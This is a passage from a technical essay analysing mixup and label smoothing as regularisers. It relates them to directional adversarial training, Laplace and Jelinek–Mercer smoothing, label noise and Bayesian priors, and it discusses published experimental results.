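Huszár also noticed that the partner's label is never used, so unlabelled examples could serve as partners. But this would no longer be mixup. An unlabelled dog never supplies a label, so a blend of 30% cat and 70% unlabelled dog is labelled "cat", with no matching "dog" label to balance it. The blends Huszár plotted for the two-moons data did not follow the crescents well.

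### What stays the same in every form

The amount of smoothing therefore depends on how one writes the loss. For α = 1 there are at least three exact forms, and the table gives the average weights that each of them assigns to a training example, leaving aside partners of the same class:

| Form of the loss | Own share of the input | Own share of the label | Smoothing ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, random order | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
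| Mixed labels, larger share first | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| Hard label of one example | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

The three forms are equally correct. They produce the same blends equally often, and the labels at each blend have the same average. Because the loss is linear in the label, a model's expected loss depends only on these two things, so it is the same in all three forms. It is lowest when the prediction at each blend equals the average label there, which is 0.7 and 0.3 for the cat-dog blend.

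So mixup gives soft targets, but they belong to points between the training examples. Label smoothing can also be written with hard labels, by sometimes replacing the true label with a random one. But it leaves the inputs unchanged, so the average label at each training input is soft in either form of the loss.

### Directional adversarial training

Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, proved the same equivalence for any distribution of mixing weights. They call the hard-label version directional adversarial training: take an example, move it part of the way towards a randomly chosen other example, and keep its label. If mixup draws λ with density m(λ), the matching density for the share of the labelled example is

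m′(λ) = λ[m(λ) + m(1−λ)].

The bracket sums over the two orders in which a pair can produce the same blend, and the factor λ is the probability that the coin picks this example's label. Inserting Beta(α, α) gives Huszár's Beta(α+1, α). The expected losses agree exactly whenever each pair occurs equally often in both orders. For randomly drawn pairs, the difference between the two sampled losses goes to zero as the number of pairs grows.

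Conventional adversarial training searches an example's neighbourhood for the point with the highest loss. Here the direction is random, although when there are many classes, most partners belong to a different one. In a master's thesis with the same title, Archambault (2020) calls the two methods analogous and proposes testing whether blending only across classes makes a network more robust to adversarial examples. Without such a test, "adversarial" is mostly a name, because the theorem does not cover worst cases.

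The equivalence also suggests a generalisation. One can start from any density m′ for the hard-label version and work back to mixed labels. The label of a blend then gives the first example the weight

g(λ) = m′(λ) / [m′(λ) + m′(1−λ)],

which need not equal its share λ of the input. Archambault and colleagues call this untied mixup. If m′ is the density of Beta(c, d), the odds g/(1−g) are the input odds λ/(1−λ) raised to the power c−d, and ordinary mixup is the case c−d = 1. A larger difference makes the labels sharper than the inputs and a smaller one makes them softer.

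This lets us test how soft the labels should be. Archambault trained an 18-layer residual network 100 times per setting on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The table gives the average test errors with cross-entropy, and its last column is calculated from the formula for g.

| Data | Ordinary training | Mixup | Untied mixup | Best Beta found | Label weight at input share 0.7 |
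|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.48% | 4.20% | 4.18% | (2.2, 0.9) | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.85% | 22.02% | 21.88% | (1.4, 0.7) | 0.64 |
| MNIST | 0.82% | 0.63% | 0.61% | (1.7, 1.0) | 0.64 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.06% | 4.59% | 4.57% | (1.7, 0.8) | 0.68 |

The best labels were sharper than mixup's on CIFAR-10 and softer on the other three datasets. The gains over mixup were at most 0.14 percentage points, and only those on CIFAR-100 and MNIST were clearly larger than chance. Because the untied family includes ordinary mixup and Archambault chose the settings by their test error, the best member could hardly have done worse than mixup. I read this as evidence that the exact softness of the labels matters little for accuracy, at least near the values that mixup uses.

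### Equal expected loss, different noise

Gradient descent works with random samples, so two methods with the same expected loss can still train differently. For the blend of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the derivative of the mixed-label loss with respect to the cat logit is p − 0.7, where p is the predicted probability of "cat". With hard labels it is p − 1 in 70% of draws and p in the other 30%. The average is the same, but when p = 0.7 the mixed label gives a gradient of zero, while the hard labels give −0.3 or 0.7. Averaged over all cat-dog blends at α = 1, hard labels add 1/6 to the variance of this derivative, and this extra variance does not shrink as the model improves.

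Archambault compared the two versions by training one network with mixup at α = 1 and another with hard labels and Beta(2, 1), for 1,000 epochs each. The hard-label version had noisier loss curves and a higher test error. Judging by the plots, its lowest error was about 3.9%, compared with 3.4% for mixup. Each version seems to have been run only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but one would expect the extra noise to raise the error. Mixing the labels thus helps in practice by replacing a random label with its average, a benefit that does not appear in the expected loss.

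The original mixup code draws a single λ for a whole batch and pairs the batch with a shuffled copy of itself. Sharing λ leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes the gradients more variable. Archambault drew a separate λ for every pair and saw smoother curves and a lower test loss, but did not separately measure the effect on the final results.

### Hard labels at the original examples

Chidambaram and colleagues also use the average label to prove that the mixup optimum gives every training example its correct class with probability 1. They find the best prediction at a point by averaging the labels of all blends in a small ball around it, then letting the ball shrink.

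Suppose the point is a cat photograph and no segment between other examples passes through it. Along the segment from this cat to a dog, the "cat" label falls linearly from 1 at the cat to 0 at the dog. If the radius of the ball is 1% of the distance to the nearest dog, every blend of this cat with a dog inside the ball has a label of at least 0.99 "cat". As the ball shrinks, the label approaches a hard "cat" label. This would happen even if no example were paired with itself, because self-pairs matter only when another segment passes through the point.

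The best logit gap between cat and dog is therefore ln((1−t)/t) at a fraction t of the way to the dog. It is 2.2 at t = 0.1 and 4.6 at t = 0.01, and it grows without limit as t goes to 0. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the best gap at the photograph itself is 4.5, however flexible the network is. A real network has finite logits and can only approximate the peak in the mixup optimum, so its confidence on the original photographs also depends on how sharply its function can bend.

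The classifier that minimises the mixup loss also keeps a margin between classes. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that it classifies a point as "cat" if the point is nearer to the cat on every segment between a cat and a non-cat that passes through it, and no segment between two non-cats passes through it (their Theorem 3.2). Such a point can be as far from a cat as half the distance between that cat and the nearest non-cat.

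With α = 1024, nearly all blends are midpoints, and in each pass through the data a network sees on average just one example paired with itself. Yet their residual networks fitted the original images almost as fast as with ordinary training. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that, for more than six points drawn from a continuous distribution, the set of all midpoints determines the original points with probability 1. If we know which pair each midpoint came from, we can recover x₁ by adding the midpoint of x₁ and x₂ to that of x₁ and x₃, then subtracting that of x₂ and x₃. The theorem shows that the pairing can be recovered too, but it does not explain why gradient descent finds the right labels.

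### When segments cross

Where two segments meet, the optimal prediction is the average of their labels. For example, if class 1 has examples at (0, 1) and (0, −1), class 2 has examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and α = 1, then every blend of two examples from the same class has that class's hard label. The vertical and horizontal segments cross at the origin, so the optimal predicted probability of class 1 is 1 along the vertical segment except at the origin, where it drops to 1/2. No continuous function can match this exactly, although one that changes steeply around the origin can come close. Ordinary training never has this problem, because its loss does not constrain the model between the examples.

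The crossing above is harmless for the four examples themselves, but it is more serious when a segment runs through a training example of another class. In the data set with points at 0, 1 and 2, where the middle point has its own class, almost all blends of the two outer points land near 1 when α is large, and they carry the outer class as a hard label. These blends are twice as common as the middle point paired with itself, because the outer points can come in either order. The remaining blends land near 0.5 and 1.5, so the average label near the middle point approaches 2/3 for the wrong class. The network that Chidambaram and colleagues trained at α = 128 came close to this, with a wrong-class probability of 0.650. They also constructed similar data sets on which mixup fails at α = 1.

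Guo, Mao and Zhang, who later co-wrote the paper on directional adversarial training, argued in 2019 that such collisions, which they called manifold intrusion, do harm. Their explanation implied that large values of α hurt performance on standard image datasets because blends conflict with real examples.

To check this, Chidambaram and colleagues took a fifth of each training set, generated one epoch of blends at α = 1024, and measured the smallest Euclidean distance between any blend and a real image of a third class. For training images, this distance was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, and the distances to test images were slightly larger. Deep networks can change their output over much shorter distances, so they can fit both the blend and the image. On this evidence, collisions are an unlikely reason for poor results at large α. However, the check leaves out images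 of the two blended classes, and a blend of a cat and a dog that lands on another cat is also a conflict.

### Models that cannot follow the average label

So far the model could take any value at any point. A restricted model has to compromise between fitting the examples and fitting the blends, even when the two do not conflict. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, gave an example with eight observations. Four are at x = −1, one of them positive, and four are at x = 1, three of them positive. The model is logistic regression, which gives a positive label probability 1/(1 + e^(−(b+wx))). Ordinary training matches the observed frequencies of 1/4 and 3/4 exactly, with b = 0 and w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

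When the observations are blended with α = 1 and the two inputs differ, the blend u is uniform on [−1, 1] and its average label is 1/2 + u/4, a straight line. The logistic curve meets this line at its ends but curves away from it in between. At u = 0.5, for example, the curve gives 0.634, while the average label is 0.625. A slightly smaller slope reduces the mixup loss, so the ordinary solution is not a mixup optimum. A flexible model could fit the line exactly and still predict 1/4 and 3/4 at its ends.

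This counterexample is conclusive, but the effect is tiny. Setting the gradient to zero gives w ≈ 1.09, which lowers the prediction at x = 1 from 0.750 to 0.748.

Hanselle and colleagues have a second example in which the difference is large. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and the model b + wx² is trained with squared error. Ordinary training fits all three points exactly with b = 0 and w = 1. The segment between the outer points passes through the middle input with label 1, which conflicts with that input's own label of 0, so this example has a real collision as well as a restricted model. The mixup optimum at α = 1 is b ≈ 0.35 and w ≈ 0.70. The prediction at the middle point rises from 0 to 0.35, while at the outer points it moves only from 1 to 1.06.

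## Soft labels as Laplace smoothing

A hard label amounts to a single observation: someone looked at the photograph once and recorded "cat". Additive smoothing with pseudo-count a turns this one count into a probability of (1 + a)/(1 + Ka) for the recorded class and a/(1 + Ka) for every other class. Label smoothing gives each other class ε/K. The two agree when

ε = Ka/(1 + Ka), or equivalently a = ε/(K(1 − ε)).

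So every uniformly smoothed label is also an additively smoothed count, and the match is exact. It does not support Laplace's own choice of a = 1, however. With ten classes, the usual ε = 0.1 corresponds to a ≈ 0.011, while a = 1 would require ε ≈ 0.91. The gap widens as the number of classes grows:

| Classes | a that matches ε = 0.1 | ε that matches a = 1 | Target for the recorded class at a = 1 |
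|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.00011 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

The total pseudo-count Ka equals ε/(1 − ε), whatever the number of classes. At ε = 0.1, it is one ninth of an observation, spread over all the classes. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) adds β times the uniform distribution to the label without normalising the sum. Dividing by 1 + β gives ordinary label smoothing with ε = β/(1 + β), so β is the total pseudo-count.

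Researchers who start from a Dirichlet prior instead of label smoothing also use very small pseudo-counts. In *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, Joo, Chung and Seo (2020) trained image classifiers to match the posterior that such a prior gives after one observation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they chose among pseudo-counts of 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. These correspond to ε between 0.01 and 0.09 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and between 0.09 and 0.5 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

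Matching the soft label to Laplace smoothing also does not determine the prior, because two different Dirichlet priors produce the same soft label. If the soft label is the posterior mean, the Dirichlet parameter is a, here 0.011, and the prior strongly favours lopsided probabilities. If it is the posterior's peak, as in *Smoothing parameter estimation framework for IBM word alignment models* (2016), the parameter is a + 1, here 1.011, and the prior is almost flat.

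### The equivalence for n-gram models

Short sequences of words recur in a training set, while photographs rarely do. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, called the history, by counting what followed that history in the training text. If "San" occurs 50 times and "Francisco" follows it 40 times, the estimated probability of "Francisco" after "San" is 0.8. Any word that never followed "San" gets probability zero, which is why these models need smoothing.

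Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, proved that label smoothing and additive smoothing give the same n-gram model. Let N_h be the number of times that history h occurs and N_hx the number of times that x follows it. Let V be the number of possible next symbols, including one that marks the end of the text. For each history, the proof minimises

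N_h KL(p_h‖q_h) + γ KL(u‖q_h),

where p_h contains the observed frequencies, q_h the model's probabilities, and γ is the strength of the pull towards the uniform distribution u. Apart from constants, this equals −Σₓ (N_hx + γ/V) ln q_h(x), which is lowest at

q_h(x) = (N_hx + γ/V)/(N_h + γ).

This is additive smoothing with a = γ/V.

The result depends on two conditions. The model must be able to set q_h separately for every history, as an n-gram model can. A neural network shares its weights among all histories, so it generally cannot reach all of these optima at once. The penalty must also count once per distinct history, however often the history occurs, and here the paper is inconsistent. Its definition of the label-smoothing objective multiplies the penalty by N_h as well, and so does label smoothing in practice, because it softens the label at every occurrence. With that factor, N_h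 cancels and the optimum becomes

q_h(x) = (1 − ε)N_hx/N_h + ε/V, with ε = γ/(1 + γ).

The uniform distribution now has the same weight whether a history was seen once or a thousand times. This is a simple case of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a 1980 method that interpolates between observed frequencies and a cruder estimate. The theorem is therefore correct for the objective in its proof, but it describes ordinary label smoothing only when every history occurs equally often.

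### Fixed and fading smoothing

The difference shows when the same input has several labels. Suppose there are ten classes, ε = 0.1 and a = 0.011, so that the two methods agree after one observation, and suppose every observation is "cat":

| Observations of the input | Weight of the prior, additive | Probability of "cat", additive | Weight of the uniform distribution, fixed | Probability of "cat", fixed |
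|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.990 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Additive smoothing has less effect as observations accumulate, so its estimates converge to the true probabilities, whereas fixed interpolation stays biased. If annotators would call a photograph "cat" 70% of the time, the fixed estimate converges to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.64 as more of them label it.

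Joo and colleagues objected to label smoothing because its constant weight may keep a model from using the label counts when there are enough of them to be informative. They also noted that most inputs in a training set are unique or very rare. In a typical image collection, therefore, label smoothing and Laplace smoothing produce identical targets. The methods differ only when there is more data. If each photograph had ten labels, Laplace smoothing with the same prior would smooth less, while label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would smooth by the same amount as before.

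*Scalable Text Mining with Sparse Generative Models* (2016) expresses Dirichlet-prior and Jelinek–Mercer smoothing in one formula, a weighted average of the observed frequencies and a background distribution. The two methods differ only in the background's weight, which is constant in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing and μ/(μ + N) under a Dirichlet prior with total pseudo-count μ and N observations. The background can be any distribution. Laplace's rule is the Dirichlet case with a uniform background and μ equal to the number of classes.

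The 1996 thesis *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports that, in practice, users of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing sorted histories into buckets and fitted a separate weight for each, instead of using one constant. It also describes work by MacKay and Peto, who tried to justify the interpolation with Dirichlet priors. On about two million words of training text, their method did slightly worse than Jelinek–Mercer smoothing with fitted weights.

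### Regularisers from other n-gram methods

Additive smoothing was never a good method for n-gram models. If it corresponds to label smoothing, which helps neural networks, then better n-gram methods might give better regularisers. Malagutti and colleagues tested this idea with a general construction. Any smoothing method takes probability away from some texts and gives it to others, so the smoothed distribution is

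p̃ = p + Z₊p₊ − Z₋p₋,

where p is the observed distribution, p₊ describes what the method adds, p₋ what it removes, and Z₊ and Z₋ are the amounts. Since cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, training on p̃ equals ordinary training plus a penalty with one term for p₊ and one for p₋.

They trained small transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with penalties derived from five smoothing methods. Good–Turing smoothing adjusts each count according to how many word sequences occur once, twice and so on. Katz smoothing leaves large counts unchanged, discounts small ones and falls back on fewer preceding words. Kneser–Essen–Ney smoothing also falls back on fewer preceding words, but scores a word by how many different words it follows, so "Francisco" scores low even if it often occurs after "San". All the methods used at most one preceding word. The table gives averages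 over five runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, so higher is better.

| Penalty derived from | Perplexity, English text (WikiText-2) | BLEU, German to English (IWSLT-14) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 147.1 | 32.86 |
| Additive smoothing | 142.1 | 33.23 |
| Good–Turing | 141.9 | 33.37 |
| Jelinek–Mercer | 137.4 | 33.67 |
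| Katz | 142.7 | 33.23 |
| Kneser–Essen–Ney | 142.3 | 33.38 |

Every penalty improved on no smoothing, and Jelinek–Mercer was the best on both tasks. When Malagutti and colleagues compared the best run of each method, only Jelinek–Mercer significantly beat additive smoothing on both tasks. On a larger English-to-German data set, it scored 27.35 against 27.07 for additive smoothing, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

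The results gave less support to the idea that better n-gram methods make better regularisers. Kneser–Essen–Ney smoothing, long considered the best method for n-gram models, was no better than additive smoothing on WikiText-2. Each penalty also corresponds only loosely to the method it comes from. The decomposition above requires a minus sign before the p₋ term of the penalty, but the paper prints a plus, and the experiments tuned the strengths of the two terms separately. I take the results as evidence that a uniform background is not the best one for text, but not as a ranking of the classical methods.

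### Carrying the interpretation over to mixup

Malagutti and colleagues do not discuss mixup. The Laplace interpretation of mixup is an inference from results about label smoothing, so we have to check which parts of it hold.

Mixup pulls labels towards the class frequencies ȳ, as the smoothed-label form of its loss showed, whereas Laplace's rule pulls them towards the uniform distribution. Laplace's rule can be made to match mixup by adding μȳ_k to class k, with μ = ε/(1 − ε), instead of adding a to every class. At α = 1, ε is 0.25 and μ is one third of an observation. In the earlier example with 90% cats and 10% dogs, the true class then gets a target of (1 + 0.3)/(4/3) = 0.975 for a cat and (1 + 0.033)/(4/3) = 0.775 for a dog, the same targets that mixup produces.

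Mixup's smoothing is again much weaker than Laplace's. Since ε cannot exceed one half in this form, μ cannot exceed one observation, however large α becomes. Laplace's rule adds a whole observation to each class, or ten in total for ten classes. With balanced classes, mixup's pseudo-count per class is at most 1/K. Even with two classes, this maximum is 0.5, the Jeffreys–Perks value, which is half of Laplace's a = 1.

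A bigger difficulty is that Laplace smoothing weakens as observations repeat, but mixup's smoothing does not. Suppose a training set contains the same photograph ten times, labelled "cat" seven times and "lynx" three times. At α = 1, mixup gives each copy a label that is 75% its own and 25% class frequencies. The average over the ten copies is therefore 75% the photograph's observed label frequencies and 25% class frequencies, the same weights as for a single copy. A Dirichlet prior with μ = 1/3 would also give the class frequencies a weight of 25% after one observation, but only 3% after ten.

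Jelinek–Mercer smoothing is therefore the closer match. Its weight can stay fixed, and the experiments above used it to combine the frequencies after a given word with the overall word frequencies, which correspond to ȳ. But the match still depends on writing the mixup loss with smoothed labels and shrunken inputs. At the photograph, a fully flexible model would again predict the unsmoothed frequencies, 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "lynx", unless another segment passes through that point. Between the photograph and one of a dog, the interpolation weight is the position along the segment. More copies of the photograph increase these blends' share of the loss but don't change their targets.

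*Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) treats mixed examples as imaginary observations. Its method is inspired by the Dirichlet process, which combines observed data with samples from a base distribution, and uses mixup to define that base distribution. Each imaginary observation is a whole mixed example with its own input and label, whereas Laplace smoothing adds counts to an already observed input.

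### The rule of succession

Laplace's rule appears in mixup a second time, in a different place. In the hard-label form of the loss, Huszár drew the share of the labelled example from Beta(α+1, α), the posterior after one success. Its mean is

(1 + α)/(1 + 2α),

which is additive smoothing of one observation with two possible outcomes and a pseudo-count of α. At α = 1 it equals 2/3. Laplace's rule of succession, the a = 1 estimate from his sunrise example, gives the same value after a single sunrise. Here the mixup strength is literally a pseudo-count, and α = 1, the setting for the CIFAR experiments, is Laplace's own choice.

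The unknown quantity is the mixing weight λ, the cat's share of a picture that blends a cat with a dog. Suppose λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the picture is labelled "cat" with probability λ and "dog" otherwise. If we know only that the label is "cat", we should expect the picture to be 2/3 cat on average. A classifier instead sees the picture and has to predict the label. For a picture that is 30% cat, the best prediction is a 0.3 probability of "cat", which doesn't depend on the 2/3 average.

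The two uses of Laplace's rule give different values when there are more than two classes. The mean share stays at 2/3 however many classes the training set has, because the coin always chooses between two examples. Laplace's rule for class probabilities would give the recorded class 2/3 with two classes but only 2/11 with ten. Evidence also doesn't accumulate in mixup, because each blend uses a new λ drawn from the prior.

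### Label noise

Label smoothing also has interpretations that need no prior. One treats the soft label as a distribution from which a label is drawn at random, so that smoothing deliberately adds label noise at rate ε. This interpretation agrees with fixed smoothing because the noise rate is the same for every copy of a photograph.

Taken at face value, the Laplace-smoothing interpretation suggests that smoothing should make real label noise worse. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik et al., 2020) compares smoothing with backward correction, a method designed to undo known noise. When the noise is uniform, backward correction subtracts the uniform component that the noise added to the labels, while smoothing adds more of it. Suppose there are ten classes, and 20% of the labels have been replaced by a uniform random draw from all ten. For an example labelled "cat", smoothing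 with ε = 0.2 gives "cat" a target of 0.82 and every other class 0.02. Backward correction gives "cat" a weight of 1.225 and every other class −0.025. Averaged over the noise, the corrected labels of true cats give "cat" a weight of 1, while the smoothed labels give it only 0.676.

Smoothing nevertheless helped in their experiments. After replacing 20% of the training labels at random, Lukasik and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and checked its predictions on the training images:

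| ε | Correctly labelled images: predicts the true class | Relabelled images: predicts the true class | Relabelled images: predicts the wrong label given in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% |

With smoothing, the network memorised fewer wrong labels and more often recovered the true class. Uniform noise does not change which class is most probable, so the best classification stays the same. Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit to shrinkage, which, like a penalty on large weights, makes it harder to fit each wrong label. The equivalence with noise is exact for the expected loss, but it is a poor guide to what a network learns from a finite training set.

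On ImageNet with the same amount of noise, smoothing raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6% at ε = 0.2 but lowered it to 70.6% at ε = 0.6. Forward correction, which passes the model's predictions through the assumed noise before comparing them with the hard labels, reached 73.4%. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 also raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.111 to 0.156.

Later work approached the same puzzle through symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if its values for all K labels add up to the same total whatever the prediction, so uniform noise only adds a constant. Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, showed that losses with penalties such as label smoothing become symmetric as the penalty grows without limit. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) still counts label smoothing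 among the loss-correction methods, and describes their effectiveness as heavily dependent on accurate noise estimates. This seems too strong for label smoothing, since Lukasik and colleagues got their best CIFAR results with ε well above the true noise rate.

Under uniform noise, nothing in the input shows how likely the label is to be wrong. Mixup adds a different kind of noise. The label is also random in the coin-flip version of its loss, but the blended picture shows how likely each label is.

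### A misspecified model

*Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) offers another interpretation, treating smoothing as a change of loss function. If the true class probabilities are π, a flexible network trained on smoothed labels learns (1 − ε)π + ε/K, so estimating π requires subtracting ε/K from its outputs and dividing by 1 − ε. This correction is the label-smoothing counterpart of the test-time rescaling that Carratino and colleagues proposed for mixup. The resulting estimates can be below 0 or above 1. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, they can range from −0.011 to 1.1.

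Yamasaki and Tanaka therefore studied a modified method that smooths both the prediction and the label before comparing them. The best prediction is then π itself, and a hard label again pushes the logit gap towards infinity. But the loss is now bounded, so one badly mislabelled example can do only limited damage.

When the model is correct, this protection makes the modified method use data less efficiently than ordinary training. For logistic regression with two parameters, Yamasaki and Tanaka calculated that its relative efficiency at ε = 0.2 ranged from 0.98 down to 0.76, depending on the true parameters. At 0.76, ordinary training needs about 76 examples to reach the precision that the modified method reaches with 100. When they moved 5% of the data to a single point, more smoothing tended to reduce the error if that point strongly contradicted the model. The evidence for robustness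 is this simulation and the loss's similarity to known robust losses. Neither applies directly to ordinary label smoothing, whose loss still grows without limit on confident mistakes.

They also compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and 20 runs per setting. Ordinary training had a test error of 7.84%.

| ε | Test error, label smoothing | Test error, modified method |
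|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.81% | 6.97% |
| 0.4 | 7.68% | 6.70% |
| 0.6 | 8.30% | 6.89% |
| 0.8 | 9.52% | 7.36% |

These errors are somewhat optimistic, because Yamasaki and Tanaka picked the best epoch of each run on the test set and trained without the usual penalty on large weights. But they did this for both methods, and the modified one was clearly better at every ε. Since the modified method sets no finite target for the logit gap on a hard label, such a target cannot be necessary for the gain. This weakens any explanation of mixup that relies only on soft labels keeping the logits small.

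## Bayesian interpretations of mixup

A Bayesian account of a training method specifies an unknown quantity, a prior for it, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels for each possible value of the unknown. The prior must not depend on those labels, because that would count them twice. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, which should become narrower as independent observations accumulate. Laplace's sunrise estimate meets this standard. The unknown is the chance of a sunrise, the prior is flat, and the posterior is much narrower after a thousand sunrises than after ten.

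Ordinary mixup does not meet the requirements for Bayesian inference, because training returns a single set of weights rather than a posterior, and the supposed prior contains the training labels. Two related methods do define a posterior, one over class probabilities and the other over network weights. Both change the training procedure, and in the versions used in practice the posterior narrows less than the theory predicts.

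### The smoothing term as a prior on predictions

The algebra is simplest for label smoothing. Take the class probabilities at one training photograph as the unknown, and give them a Dirichlet prior with parameters 1 + μ/K, where μ is the total pseudo-count. Up to a constant, the logarithm of this prior is (μ/K) Σₖ ln pₖ. The label y adds the log-likelihood ln p_y. If a network supplies the probabilities for every photograph, the total over the training set is

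Σᵢ [ ln p_yᵢ(xᵢ) + (μ/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(xᵢ) ].

The negative of each bracket is (1 + μ) times the cross-entropy between the prediction and a smoothed label with ε = μ/(1 + μ). Minimising the label-smoothing loss therefore maximises this posterior, which gives the MAP estimate. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) gave this derivation in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, and the proof in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* adapts it.

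*Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) works out the Dirichlet densities for three classes. A hard label corresponds to parameters (2, 1, 1), with the peak at certainty. Smoothing with ε = 0.5 gives (5/3, 7/6, 7/6), which peaks at the soft label itself, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). If we instead weaken the hard label by counting it as two thirds of an observation, the parameters are (5/3, 1, 1) and, unlike with smoothing, the peak stays at certainty.

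The peak of a posterior is a poor summary of it, partly because the peak's position depends on the scale. Changing from probabilities to logits multiplies the density by p₁ × … × p_K, which raises every exponent by one. The prior that produces a given soft label therefore has parameters μ/K on the logit scale, instead of 1 + μ/K on the probability scale. These two priors gave the same soft label in the discussion of Laplace smoothing.

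The derivation treats each photograph's probabilities as unknown and uses the network as a convenient way to estimate them all at once, but training adjusts the network's weights. As a prior on the weights, the smoothing term is a product with one factor for each training photograph, so ten times as many photographs make it ten times as strong. Because this prior grows with the data, more data never outweigh it, which is why label smoothing keeps the same strength however many labels a photograph has.

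For mixup, the smoothed-label form of the loss gives a similar expression, with shrunken inputs and Dirichlet parameters 1 + μȳₖ, where μ is 1/3 at α = 1. This prior depends on the training labels through the class frequencies ȳ, but the problem is mild. Statisticians often estimate priors from the data, which is called empirical Bayes, and no single label has much effect on ȳ.

The rest of the mixup loss is harder to fit into a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose mixup blends a cat photograph and a dog photograph with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Ordinary training has no term for this input, so if the likelihood is that of ordinary training, the factor mixup adds, p_cat^0.7 × p_dog^0.3, must belong to the prior. If the second photograph had also been labelled "cat", the factor would have been p_cat. This prior therefore can't be specified before seeing both labels, which the likelihood then uses again.

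*Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) considers the same approach for a different loss term and calls the resulting data-dependent prior "controversial". A milder case is the prior used by Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), which favours confident predictions at the training inputs without favouring any particular class. It depends on the inputs but not on their labels, so no label counts twice. Mixup's prior does depend on the labels, so they are counted twice.

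Alternatively, the factor p_cat^0.7 × p_dog^0.3 could be part of the likelihood, as 0.7 of an observation of "cat" and 0.3 of an observation of "dog" at a synthetic input. This avoids a prior that contains labels, but leaves open how many observations a set of blends should count as.

### Training towards a whole posterior

Joo and colleagues kept the whole posterior over the class probabilities at an input instead of reducing it to a soft label. With the small pseudo-count a per class mentioned earlier and label counts n₁, …, n_K at the input, this posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters a + nₖ. The network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters Aₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ are the logits. Its mean is the usual softmax prediction. Adding a positive constant to all logits leaves the mean unchanged but makes the distribution narrower, so the overall level of the logits,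 which ordinary training does not use, now measures the network's certainty about its probabilities.

For an example with label y, Joo and colleagues minimise

ψ(A₀) − ψ(A_y) + KL(Dir(A)‖Dir(a)),

where A₀ is the sum of the Aₖ and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first two terms are the average of −ln π_y when the class probabilities π are drawn from the network's distribution. The last term keeps that distribution close to the prior. The sum is lowest when the network's parameters are exactly a for every class, plus 1 for the class y, which is the posterior after one observation.

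A soft label keeps only the mean of this posterior. With ten classes and a = 0.01, one "cat" label gives "cat" a mean probability of 0.918, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A hundred labels, 92 of them "cat", give a mean of 0.919, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The two soft labels are practically identical, although the second is based on a hundred times as much evidence.

The posterior in their theory therefore narrows with more data, as it should, but the distribution learned with their training loss does not, because that loss includes the prior term once per example. If the same photograph occurs a hundred times, so does the prior term, and the best output has parameters equal to a plus the label frequencies, with a standard deviation of 0.19 again. To obtain the real posterior, one would have to include the prior term once per distinct photograph. This makes no difference for image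 collections without duplicates, which their experiments used, so those experiments never tested the narrowing.

Small pseudo-counts made the gradients explode, because the derivative of ψ exceeds 10,000 at 0.01. Joo and colleagues therefore set a = 1 and multiplied the KL term by a small number κ. The optimum is then 1 for each class, plus 1/κ for the observed one. Its mean is the same as for a = κ, and multiplying all parameters by κ after training recovers the intended width. They still needed gradient clipping and a gradual increase in the learning rate to train deep networks.

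The table gives test errors for a 50-layer residual network. The middle column shows the errors without the KL term. Dropping this term removes the prior but still averages over class probabilities.

| Data | Ordinary training | Without the prior | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.76% | 5.68% | 5.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.00% | 24.69% | 23.86% |

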